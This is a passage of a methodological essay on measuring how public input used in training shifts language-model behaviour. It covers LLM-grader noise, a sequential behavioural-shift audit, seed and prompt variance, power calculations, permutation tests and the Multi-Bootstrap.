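A language model used as a grader can give the same response different scores, but these random errors largely average out. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures, used GPT-5.4 to grade 10,000 outputs three times. The listed systems' average scores moved by less than 0.4 points out of 100.

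Single verdicts are much less stable, especially between similar responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two good responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the grader's majority verdict. It took 11 repeats to get the same majority verdict as all 50 with 95 percent probability. When the same models scored the responses separately, the average gap was under 0.4 points on a 10-point scale, so they were often choosing between nearly equal answers. Newer graders may do better, but models trained on input from two different publics will also often give very similar answers.

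Repeated grading doesn't correct a grader that is consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports a grader's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores given by the most lenient and the harshest models were 219 points apart, even though every model's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

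A harsh grader does little damage if it scores both arms. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a second grader scored AI-written research reports 8.0 points lower on average than the first but ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Changing the grader between arms can distort the comparison, as can changing the model that labels the training data. Sunkavalli found that scores on the same essays dropped by 133 points between two successive versions of one Claude model.

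The safest procedure is to save all the responses, shuffle both arms together, and grade everything at the end with one fixed version of the grader. If grading must span several months, the developer can regularly regrade a fixed set of responses to check for drift. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

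Grading each trait in a separate request also helps. When a grader scores several traits at once, a favorable judgment on one can raise its scores on the others. For example, a grader that rates the political answers as balanced might also score them higher on unrelated qualities. Separate requests cut this tendency roughly in half in Sunkavalli's test.

### When errors differ between the arms

Suppose the grader recognizes a share $h$ of balanced answers and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of unbalanced ones. If the true share of balanced answers is $p$, the measured share is

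$$hp + f(1-p).$$

When $h$ and $f$ are the same in both arms, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $h - f$. A grader with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ turns a true gap of 10 points into a measured gap of 8. Grading error that is equal in both arms therefore makes an effect look smaller but can't create one.

However, the grader may make different errors in each arm. Suppose half the answers in each arm are balanced, but the unbalanced answers in arm B are longer and the grader wrongly accepts 25 percent of them. If the grader makes no other errors, arm A would score 50 percent and arm B 62.5 percent, although the models are equally balanced. Training with more seeds would make this false difference look more certain.

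Length is a realistic cause of such errors. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned models' first responses were on average 71 characters longer than the other models'. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57. The fine-tuned models wrote about 49 characters more than the original model, so length alone would multiply their odds by about 1.25. The actual figures were 1.31 for the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings and 1.46 for the one that also adapted to each person. Length could therefore account for much of the advantage, but this estimate is rough because longer responses may also have been better in other ways. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank much more than the adapted model's, which remained significant.

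Adjusting for length isn't always right. If the public asked for more detail, longer answers are part of the effect. A balanced answer also has to be longer than a one-sided answer of the same quality, because it contains more arguments. The developer should report length separately and give the main result with and without the adjustment. If the effect disappears after adjustment, people can check whether the longer answers contain arguments for both sides.

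Blind grading prevents errors that come from knowing which arm is which. Kirk and colleagues gave the models anonymous names and randomized their positions on the screen. Position had little effect on human participants, who ranked the first model best 24.1 percent of the time and the last 28.6 percent. But when GPT-4o took the participants' place and held the conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9 percent of the time and the last only 7.2 percent. Randomizing the order, or having the grader judge each pair in both orders, is therefore particularly important when the grader is a language model.

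Human checks should cover both arms. If people grade 200 random responses from each arm without knowing their source, the developer can estimate $h$ and $f$ separately for A and B. In the example above, about 100 of each arm's responses would be unbalanced, probably enough to notice that the grader accepts 25 percent of them in one arm and 10 percent in the other. A single agreement figure for both arms could hide this difference. The grader in Fraser and colleagues' study had agreed well with people when its developers tested it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But that figure came from other models' responses and doesn't show whether the grader's errors were equally common for every fine-tuned model.

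Missing grades can also bias the result. The second grader in *BenchBench-Cloning* refused to grade 63 of 450 attempts because of its safety policy. If one public's input leads a model to discuss dangerous topics more openly, a grader might refuse to grade more of that arm's responses. Leaving those responses out would hide the change the developer wants to measure, but people can grade them instead.

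### A sequential test for behavioral shift

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for whether a model's behavior has changed since an earlier evaluation. The test compares the full distribution of scores, not only the average, so it could detect a rise in extreme answers that leaves the average unchanged. It needs only the models' responses.

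The inputs are the original model $M$, the new model $M'$, a supply of prompts, and a grader that gives each response a score from 0 to 1. The tester also chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change to ignore. The test works like a series of bets that the two models differ, starting with a wealth of 1:

1. Both models answer a batch of prompts, and the grader scores the responses. Call the scores on prompt $i$ $b_i$ for $M$ and $b_i'$ for $M'$.
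2. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier batches, turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Its training rewards it for giving higher numbers to the scores of $M$ than to those of $M'$.
3. The test multiplies the wealth by the betting score for the batch:

$$S_t = \prod_{i} \frac{1 + \phi(b_i) - \phi(b_i')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

4. If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on all the scores so far, and the next batch begins.

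The wealth grows if the network has learned to distinguish the two models' scores well enough to offset the tolerance, which reduces the wealth at every bet. With $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, the tolerance divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the gains from the bets must exceed that factor for the wealth to grow.

Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the models as the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network could achieve. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected factor by which each prompt multiplies the tester's wealth is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1. The wealth is then not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The tester can therefore check the result after every batch and stop at any time without raising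 the false-alarm rate above $\alpha$.

The test worked well for its original purpose. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time. When they compared a model with itself, using different random draws for the responses, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

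That check covers sampling noise but not training noise. With no tolerance and enough prompts, the test should detect almost any difference between two models trained on the same public's input with different seeds.

A test of public input therefore needs a tolerance based on the distances between seeds. Richter and colleagues instead set theirs at 0.0038 for toxicity, the distance that resulted from changing one model's sampling settings, and 0.0072 for translation, the distance that resulted from adding examples to the prompt. Neither figure measures the distance between two training runs.

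A developer with five runs in arm A can measure the distances between all ten pairs and set $\varepsilon$ to the largest. The estimated distances depend on how much data the network gets, and some of Richter and colleagues' were still rising when they had used all their prompts. Every pair therefore needs the same number of prompts, batch size and kind of network.

Even this tolerance wouldn't make a single comparison between arms reliable. If the input had no effect, a run from arm B would be just like a sixth run from arm A. Six runs form 15 pairs, and each pair is equally likely to be the furthest apart. So the chance that a given pair of runs, one from A and one from B, is further apart than all ten pairs within A is at least 1 in 15 and could be as high as 1 in 3. The 5 percent guarantee doesn't cover this risk, because it assumes the true distance is within the tolerance.

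The test is more useful for screening, for instance to find out with little effort which behaviors deserve a full comparison with several runs per arm. It can also miss changes that cancel out across prompts, because the network receives only the scores, not the questions. If arm B became more balanced on gun laws and less balanced on taxes, the overall spread of scores could stay the same, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would show the change.

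## Deciding how many runs, prompts and responses are needed

A full comparison needs several training runs per arm, a set of prompts, and at least one response from every model to every prompt. Training another model usually costs far more than collecting another thousand responses, so a developer may prefer to train only a few models and collect many responses from each. How well that works depends on where the noise comes from, because extra runs, prompts and responses each average out a different part of it.

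### The variance of the difference between arms

Suppose each arm has $n$ runs with unrelated seeds, and every model gives $k$ responses to each of the same $m$ prompts. Four things can push the measured difference away from the true effect:

1. Some runs score higher than others on all the prompts. $R$ is the variance of these overall shifts, or the seed variance.
2. The input affects some prompts more than others. Votes for balance might raise the share of balanced answers by 30 points on gun laws and not at all on taxes. $P$ is the variance of the effect across prompts.
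3. A run can be unusually balanced on particular prompts, beyond its general tendency. $Q$ is the variance of these run-by-prompt quirks.
4. A model gives different responses to the same prompt. $E$ is the variance of the scores of those responses.

Averaging over $n$ runs divides the seed variance by $n$. Each arm has its own runs, so the difference between the arms contains this noise twice, which gives $2R/n$. The run-by-prompt quirks average out over $nm$ combinations in each arm, and the response noise over $nmk$ responses. $P$ appears only once because it already describes a difference between arms, and only more prompts can reduce it. Prompts also differ in how easily any model gives them a balanced answer, but both arms answer the same prompts, so those differences cancel. The total is

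$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{2R}{n} + \frac{P}{m} + \frac{2Q}{nm} + \frac{2E}{nmk}.$$

Psychologists have the same problem when each participant gets one of two treatments and everyone responds to the same pictures or words. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives a formula for that design. It becomes the formula used here if runs replace participants, prompts replace pictures or words, and each model responds to each prompt several times.

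In an invented example, the developer has 400 prompts, and the standard deviations are 3 points between runs, 20 for the effect across prompts, 15 for run-by-prompt quirks and 40 between responses. (A yes-or-no score has a standard deviation of 40 points when a model gives a balanced answer 80 percent of the time.) The variances are therefore $R = 9$, $P = 400$, $Q = 225$ and $E = 1600$.

| | 5 runs per arm, 5 responses | 5 runs per arm, 50 responses | 10 runs per arm, 5 responses |
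|---|---|---|---|
| $2R/n$ | 3.60 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| $P/m$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $2Q/(nm)$ | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| $2E/(nmk)$ | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 5.15 | 4.86 | 3.07 |
| Standard error | 2.27 points | 2.20 points | 1.75 points |

Collecting ten times as many responses, 200,000 instead of 20,000, hardly changes the standard error, while doubling the number of runs lowers it by almost a quarter. The developer could also keep the total at 20,000 responses but write 2,000 prompts and collect one response to each from every model. That would lower the standard error to 2.04 points without extra training, although single responses make it harder to compare the arms prompt by prompt.

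Research on comparing finished models puts more weight on repeated responses. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if question difficulty is spread evenly, a second response per question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that response noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, comparing typical models question by question and averaging over many responses reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Neither calculation includes variance from retraining. Retraining accounts for 70 percent of the variance in the invented example, so even perfect measurement of ten models would leave most of the noise.

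### From a standard error to a number of runs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Detecting it usually means getting a p-value below 0.05. For an effect of $d$ points, the standard error has to be at most $d/(z_1+z_2)$, where $z_1$ is 1.96 for that p-value and $z_2$ is 0.84 for 80 percent power or 1.28 for 90 percent. In the example, detecting 4 points with 80 percent power requires a standard error of 1.43, or a variance of 2.04. Solving for $n$ gives

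$$n = \frac{2R + 2Q/m + 2E/(mk)}{\left(\dfrac{d}{z_1+z_2}\right)^2 - \dfrac{P}{m}} = \frac{20.7}{2.04 - 1.00} \approx 20.$$

The developer therefore needs about 20 runs per arm, or 40 models. With only 200 prompts, $P/m$ would rise to 2 and the developer would need about 600 runs per arm. With 196 prompts or fewer, no number of runs would be enough. Judd and colleagues describe the same limit in psychology, where a small set of pictures can cap an experiment's power no matter how many people take part.

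If the developer wants to draw conclusions only about these 400 prompts, the term $P/m$ drops out and about 11 runs per arm are enough. Wang accepts this narrower aim when the exact questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Prompts about politics normally represent all the political questions users might ask, so the developer usually needs the larger number of runs.

$P$ is the hardest of the four variances to know in advance, because measuring it takes two arms. The developer could get the data from a small comparison between the original and reversed inputs, then calculate the difference between the arms' average scores for each prompt. The variance of these differences across prompts is about $P + 2Q/n + 2E/(nk)$, so subtracting the last two terms gives an estimate of $P$. It may well be lower than the 400 in the example. When Wang used 500 programming problems to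 compare two models that had started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from response noise. By that ratio, $P$ would be about 90, and 12 runs per arm would be enough. But programming skill may improve fairly evenly across problems, while public input on a few topics could affect some prompts far more than others.

All these numbers come from a normal approximation, which treats the size of the noise as known. With few runs, the developer has to estimate it from the same data, and the t-test's stricter threshold makes effects harder to detect. This correction raises the 11 runs to 12 and matters more in smaller experiments. For conclusions about fixed prompts, the smallest effect that five runs per arm can detect is about 14 percent larger than the approximation implies. With three runs per arm, it is about a third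 larger.

### The simpler formula and the Greek study

A developer who has measured the seed baseline on the chosen prompts doesn't need to separate $R$, $Q$ and $E$. The standard deviation between runs, $s$, already contains all three, since $s^2 = R + Q/m + E/(mk)$. For conclusions limited to those prompts, the number of runs per arm is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

Detecting an effect as large as $s$ with 80 percent power requires about 16 runs per arm, and detecting one half as large requires about 63. In the invented example, $s$ is 3.2 points, so detecting a 4-point effect requires 11 runs per arm, as before.

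Adding a separate allowance for the error from a limited number of test questions would be a mistake. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives an example from 25 language models tested on the sentiment of sentences. The models agreed on most sentences, so their scores varied less than the usual error bar for that number of sentences would suggest. Adding the error from the limited number of sentences to $s^2$ would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. However, $s$ does not reflect $P$, because every run in an arm has the same input, so a developer who wants to generalize beyond the chosen prompts has to add $P/m$ separately.

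*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies this formula to the 4.4-point spread between its Greek models. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 percent power would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The researchers could not do that many runs in either case. At 80 percent power, the numbers would have been 8 and 30. But the 95 percent interval for the spread is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the larger effect with 90 percent power could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm.

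### Seed budgets and pilot runs

Ginjala and colleagues used the spread between their speech models to calculate a seed budget, a table of how many runs per configuration are needed to detect a given difference with 80 percent power. The table covers both the normalized gap and the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's.

| Measure | Standard deviation between seeds | Runs to detect a difference of 0.5 | Runs to detect a difference of 1.0 |
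|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized gap, ethnicity | 0.108 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio, ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 | 2 |
| Ratio, accent | 1.219 | 94 | 24 |
| Ratio, gender | 0.193 | 3 | 1 |

They warn that the entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude and that 94 should be read as "more than anyone will train", not as a plan. This is reasonable, since six runs leave the standard deviation so uncertain that the true requirement for that entry could be anywhere from about 36 to 560. The entries of 1 need just as much caution, because they assume that the developer already knows the spread. The budget also doesn't carry over to other training conditions. For the ethnicity ratio, the requirement fell from five runs to one when the models were trained on 960 hours of speech instead of 460.

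A small first round of training, called a pilot, can provide an estimate of the spread for a particular experiment. Knopov and Shvai tested how well this works on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. For each pilot, they drew five runs per method, calculated the required number of runs from the spread, and then drew that many new runs. They were testing for equivalence, but choosing the number of runs poses the same problem here. They aimed for 80 percent power but got 66 percent in one setting and 60 percent in a stricter one, because two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs.

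One cause was that small samples usually understate the spread. The other was that a few seeds produced much worse classifiers, and a set of ten pilot runs included none of the worst 5 percent of seeds about 60 percent of the time. The Greek study's seed 43 suggests that fine-tuned language models may have the same problem. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, an early guide to this kind of planning for reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also warn that a test's real error rates can differ from its stated ones when scores violate the test's assumptions.

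To address this, Knopov and Shvai plan with the upper end of a confidence interval for the pilot variance instead of the estimate. Using a bound that should exceed the true variance 80 percent of the time raised the power to 80 and 78 percent. In the stricter setting, it also raised the typical requirement from 24 runs per method to 39, when 33 would have been enough. For ten pilot runs split between two arms, this bound multiplies the estimated variance, and so roughly the number of runs, by 1.74. For a seed baseline of five runs in one arm, the factor is about 2.4.

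The simplest procedure leaves the pilot runs out of the final comparison. Reusing them saves training, but a pilot that happens to show little spread leads to a small experiment. Including its runs in the results then makes the noise look smaller than it is. Knopov and Shvai advise checking the error rate separately if the pilot runs count toward the result. A developer who sets the number of runs before looking at the baseline scores can use the baseline runs in arm A without this problem.

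### Working with a small budget

Few developers will train 40 models to test one change in public input, but there are several ways to make the experiment cheaper.

One way to reduce the computing needed is to use a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different collections of text. Models with 57 million parameters took 175 times less computing than models with 760 million, yet the datasets that gave the small models lower prediction error generally did the same for the large ones. The match was weaker on two of six tests for the smallest models. These results are encouraging, but whole collections of text differ far more than two publics' preferences do, and prediction error doesn't measure behavior. A developer who uses small models gives up direct evidence about the large one, but could recover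 some by repeating the most important comparison at full size.

Smaller models may also be noisier. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, reports a standard deviation between three seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 or less for those with 32 billion. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of runs needed to detect the same effect. A 7-billion-parameter run takes very roughly a fifth of the computing of a 32-billion one, so needing four times as many runs could erase most of the saving. Three seeds are too few to be sure that the spread differs, so it is worth measuring the baseline at both sizes if possible.

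Training adapters such as LoRA saves computing while keeping the large model. Ginjala and colleagues trained adapters, and they point out that their result covers only the further adaptation of a finished model. Similarly, a test that trains adapters on public input can't establish what training all the weights on that input would do.

Making a larger change to the input is often the most effective way to reduce the number of runs, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. In the invented example, conclusions about the 400 prompts would take 12 runs per arm for an effect of 4 points, but only 4 per arm for an effect of 8 points, even after the small-sample correction. The developer can get a larger effect by reversing votes instead of removing participants, but then learns less about realistic disagreements.

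Better measures can increase the effect relative to the noise without changing the input. *Signal and Noise* reports that dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark sometimes made its comparisons more reliable, even with fewer than half the questions left. Scoring the probability of the text instead of marking answers right or wrong also helped, as did averaging scores from several checkpoints near the end of training. However, a narrower set of prompts supports a narrower conclusion, a probability may not match what users see, and an average over checkpoints doesn't describe the one model a developer would release.

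The same researchers found that benchmarks whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run also tended to vary most between seeds. A developer can therefore discard noisy measures after training one model, but still needs the seed baseline.

Testing fewer measures also reduces the number of runs needed. If the developer tests ten measures and lowers the p-value threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.005 to keep false alarms rare, reaching 80 percent power takes about 70 percent more runs. Dropping measures removes the chance to discover side effects on them, unless the developer still reports them as exploratory results.

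Several altered inputs can share one control arm, so comparing three altered inputs takes four arms instead of six. For a fixed total number of runs, the most precise split gives the control arm $\sqrt{g}$ times as many runs as each of the $g$ altered arms, or twice as many when there are four. But sharing a control means the comparisons are no longer independent. If the control models happen to refuse unusually often, every altered input will seem to reduce refusals. Reusing control runs from an older project is also risky, because the code or hardware may have changed since.

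A developer can also estimate noise by repeating runs in one setting and apply that estimate to others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned only one model in each of its settings, then repeated one setting five times to judge how reliable the single runs were. The researchers chose a setting that had varied a lot in earlier work, to get closer to a worst case. They acknowledge that one setting, on one model and with an earlier version of the training recipe, can't establish the spread in the others. A developer who did the same in a test of public input would be assuming that the changed arm is no noisier than the repeated one.

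Finally, the developer can train in batches and stop once the answer is clear, but must set the stopping rule beforehand. Checking for a p-value below 0.05 after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 14 percent. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure for comparing reinforcement-learning programs that avoids this by using thresholds that account for the repeated tests. In the paper's main illustration, the procedure trains five runs of each program, tests the difference in scores against random regroupings of them, and trains five more of each if the result is unclear, up to a maximum set in advance.

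With a maximum of 30 runs, the procedure found a difference between two programs after five runs each on one simulated robot task, but reached the maximum on another without finding one. The procedure may therefore not reduce the number of runs, and the developer needs the resources to complete the maximum. With few runs, the procedure guarantees its error rate only when testing whether the two sets of scores come from the same distribution. The guarantee holds for a difference in averages only with many runs.

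### Why significant effects from small experiments are too large

An experiment with low power often misses real effects, and it exaggerates the ones it finds. In the invented example with five runs per arm and five responses per prompt, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 4 points, an estimate can be significant only if noise has made it too high. The table shows how these problems vary with the true effect, using the normal approximation and a standard error of 2.27 points.

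| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| 2 points | 14% | 5.6 points | 2% |
| 4 points | 42% | 6.1 points | Almost none |
| 8 points | 94% | 8.3 points | Almost none |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same for any true effect from 1 to 4 points. A developer who sees a significant difference of 5 or 6 points in such an experiment therefore learns very little about whether public input moved the model by one point or four.

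Statisticians call exaggerating the size of an effect a Type M (magnitude) error and getting its direction wrong a Type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme calculation by Gelman and Carlin, in which significant results from a study with 6 percent power exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24 percent of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same pattern in comparisons of language classifiers. Both errors grow when the test set is small, when the true difference is small, and when the two models disagree on many individual answers.

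Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse, and *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that correcting for multiple comparisons has this effect. If the developer in the example tested ten measures, each at a threshold of 0.005, an estimate would have to reach 6.4 points to count as significant. Stopping early has a similar effect, because an experiment is most likely to stop when the first few runs happen to show a large difference.

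An exaggerated effect also leads to a follow-up experiment that is too small, as *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) describes. Suppose the true effect is 4 points and the first experiment reports 6.1. A developer who plans for 6.1 would train 6 runs per arm instead of 20 and expect 80 percent power. The actual power would be about 47 percent, so the follow-up would miss the real effect about half the time. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and to estimate the effect's size from the new runs alone, whether or not they reach significance.

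## Analyzing the runs and stating the result

After training and grading, the developer has a score for every response. In the invented power example, two arms with five runs each, 400 prompts and five responses per prompt produce 20,000 scores. But those scores come from only ten trained models, and the analysis must account for that.

### Why responses don't count as repetitions

A change in public input acts once per run, during training. All of a model's responses share the same training noise, so 2,000 responses from one model are not 2,000 independent measurements of the input's effect. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore uses the training run as its unit of replication and treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of that run.

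The power example shows what happens if a developer ignores this. Suppose the developer trains one model per arm and the new input has no effect on any prompt, so $P = 0$. The other variances are still $R = 9$ between runs, $Q = 225$ for run-by-prompt quirks and $E = 1600$ between responses. A test that compares the two models prompt by prompt counts only $Q$ and $E$, so it puts the standard error at

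$$\sqrt{\frac{2Q + 2E/k}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{450 + 640}{400}} = 1.65 \text{ points}.$$

It declares a significant difference if the gap exceeds $1.96 \times 1.65 = 3.24$ points. But the gap also includes the training luck of both models, so its true standard deviation is $\sqrt{2R + 2.73} = 4.55$ points. The chance of a false alarm is

$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.24}{4.55}\right)\right] \approx 0.48,$$

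where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test is supposed to have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and its actual rate is 48 percent. With 4,000 prompts it would be 81 percent, because the threshold shrinks while the training noise stays.

Training more models doesn't help if the test still ignores the differences between them. With five runs per arm, the threshold and the true standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the rate stays at 48 percent. Knopov and Shvai found the same problem in simulations with large seed noise, where a nominal 95 percent interval from resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time, whether there were two runs per method or twelve.

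Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same network 100,000 times on each of seven text-labeling tasks and tested pairs of models that differed only in their random numbers. Between 10.7 and 34.5 percent of the pairs differed significantly, depending on the task. When each side was instead the best of 50 runs, chosen using separate development data, the range was still 9.4 to 29.1 percent. A developer who trains several models per arm and compares the best one from each would therefore still get many false alarms.

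Prompts can be overcounted too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 195 test items came from only 75 distinct prompts. Counting all 195 as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.6. A developer who paraphrases 50 political questions to make 200 still has only 50 independent questions.

The simplest sound analysis averages each model's responses into one score and compares the runs' scores with a t-test. It helps to look at those scores first, because a modest average change can come from a large change in only a few runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model 16 times on stored answers to math problems, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run went from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. Without that run, the average gain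 would have been about 0.4 points.

### Permutation tests of arm labels

A t-test assumes that average scores are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with five runs. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. If the input made no difference, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and the ten models could just as well have been divided into two groups of five in any other way. The developer does the following:

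1. Calculate the gap between the average scores of the two arms.
2. Reassign the labels to the models in every possible way, keeping five in each arm, and calculate the gap each time.
3. Count the assignments, including the actual one, whose gap is at least as large in either direction. Their share of the total is the p-value.

The labels have to move with whole runs. Shuffling individual responses between the arms would bring back the inflated false-alarm rate.

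The invented scores from the discussion of shared seeds were 60, 63, 65, 58 and 64 in arm A and 64, 66, 66, 61 and 68 in arm B, so the arm means differ by 3 points. If we ignore the pairing, the ten scores can be divided into two arms of five in 252 ways. In 38 of these, the means differ by at least 3 points in either direction, so the p-value is 38/252, or about 0.15.

When the runs share seeds, the developer instead flips the signs of the paired differences, which were 4, 3, 1, 3 and 4. Only two of the 32 possible sign patterns, all positive and all negative, give an average of 3 points or more in either direction. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. Five differences have too few sign patterns to produce a lower p-value.

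| Runs per arm | Smallest two-sided p-value, permuting labels | Smallest two-sided p-value, flipping signs of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

A paired t-test on the same five differences gives a p-value of 0.005. The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes a normal distribution and extrapolates into the tails. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), a fine-tuning study with five paired seeds, uses the t-test for this reason, a choice made before the main runs. The choice is defensible, but the result then depends on the normality assumption, which five differences can't verify. A developer who wants a significant result without that assumption needs at least six pairs.

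With 20 runs per arm, there are about 138 billion ways to assign the labels, so the developer has to draw a random sample of them. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the p-value in that case as $(b+1)/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of random assignments drawn and $b$ is the number that give a larger gap than the actual assignment. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the actual assignment is also one of the possibilities. If none of 9,999 random assignments gives a larger gap, the p-value is 0.0001.

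Permutation tests have exactly the stated false-alarm rate even in small samples, as *Fast Approximation of Small p-values in Permutation Tests by Partitioning the Permutations* (2016) points out. As with AdaStop, this guarantee doesn't hold with few runs if the test is only about whether the averages differ, but the actual rate is usually close to the stated one if both arms have the same number of runs.

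### Resampling runs and prompts with the Multi-Bootstrap

The tests above compare the arms on one fixed set of prompts. To draw conclusions about all the political questions users might ask, the developer also has to allow for the choice of prompts. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues does this by resampling both. For five runs per arm with unrelated seeds, it works like this:

1. Make a table for each arm, with a row for each prompt, a column for each run, and the average score of the responses in each cell.
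2. Draw 400 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for both arms.
3. Draw five runs with replacement from arm A, and separately draw five from arm B.
4. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn prompts in each arm, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.

The middle 95 percent of the resulting differences form an interval for the effect. The share of differences that fall on the wrong side of zero is a one-sided p-value. A developer who didn't predict a direction should double the p-value.

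In a paired design, step 3 draws five seeds once and uses the matching runs from both arms.

Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on gender bias. They used BERT in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly the program's choices for 60 occupations correlated with the actual shares of women and men in those jobs. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias of this kind. They then trained each of their 25 BERT models further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns.

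The correlation fell by 0.162 on average, from 0.423 to 0.261. Correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 in the retrained ones, so someone comparing one model of each kind could easily have seen no improvement. Each retrained model had started from one of the originals, so the researchers could use a paired test, which gave a p-value of 0.001.

Twenty-five new models trained from scratch on the swapped text had an average correlation of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models given only extra training, a difference of −0.064. The new models had no partners, so this comparison was unpaired.

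| What the analysis resampled | p-value for the difference of −0.064 |
|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds only | 0.005 |

With 25 models on each side, variation between seeds is very unlikely to explain why the new models were less biased on these 60 occupations. But 60 occupations is a small sample, and another 60 might have shown no difference. A developer who tests the effect of public input on a few dozen prompts could likewise find a clear effect on those prompts but have only weak evidence about others.

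Resampling rows and columns independently tends to overstate the uncertainty slightly. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows this and cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for data of this kind.

With very few runs, the interval comes out too narrow instead. If the developer has two runs and draws two with replacement, half the draws contain the same run twice. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large seed noise, a nominal 95 percent interval from resampling both runs and items had a true coverage of 84 percent with two runs per method. Coverage rose to 94 or 95 percent with five to eight runs, but it was only 90 percent with five runs when the models' scores on individual items were more strongly correlated. Knopov and Shvai recommend a t-interval on the run scores when there are three runs or fewer.

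### Influence as a hypothesis test

Retraining tests usually measure the effect of a whole input set, but a developer may also want to know which statements or ratings mattered. Most methods for estimating this give each training example a single score, which can change from seed to seed. *f-INE* addresses this by defining influence in terms of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a run used the full training set, and the alternative is that it used the training set without a subset $S$. The easier it is to distinguish these hypotheses using the outcome of training, the more influence $S$ has.

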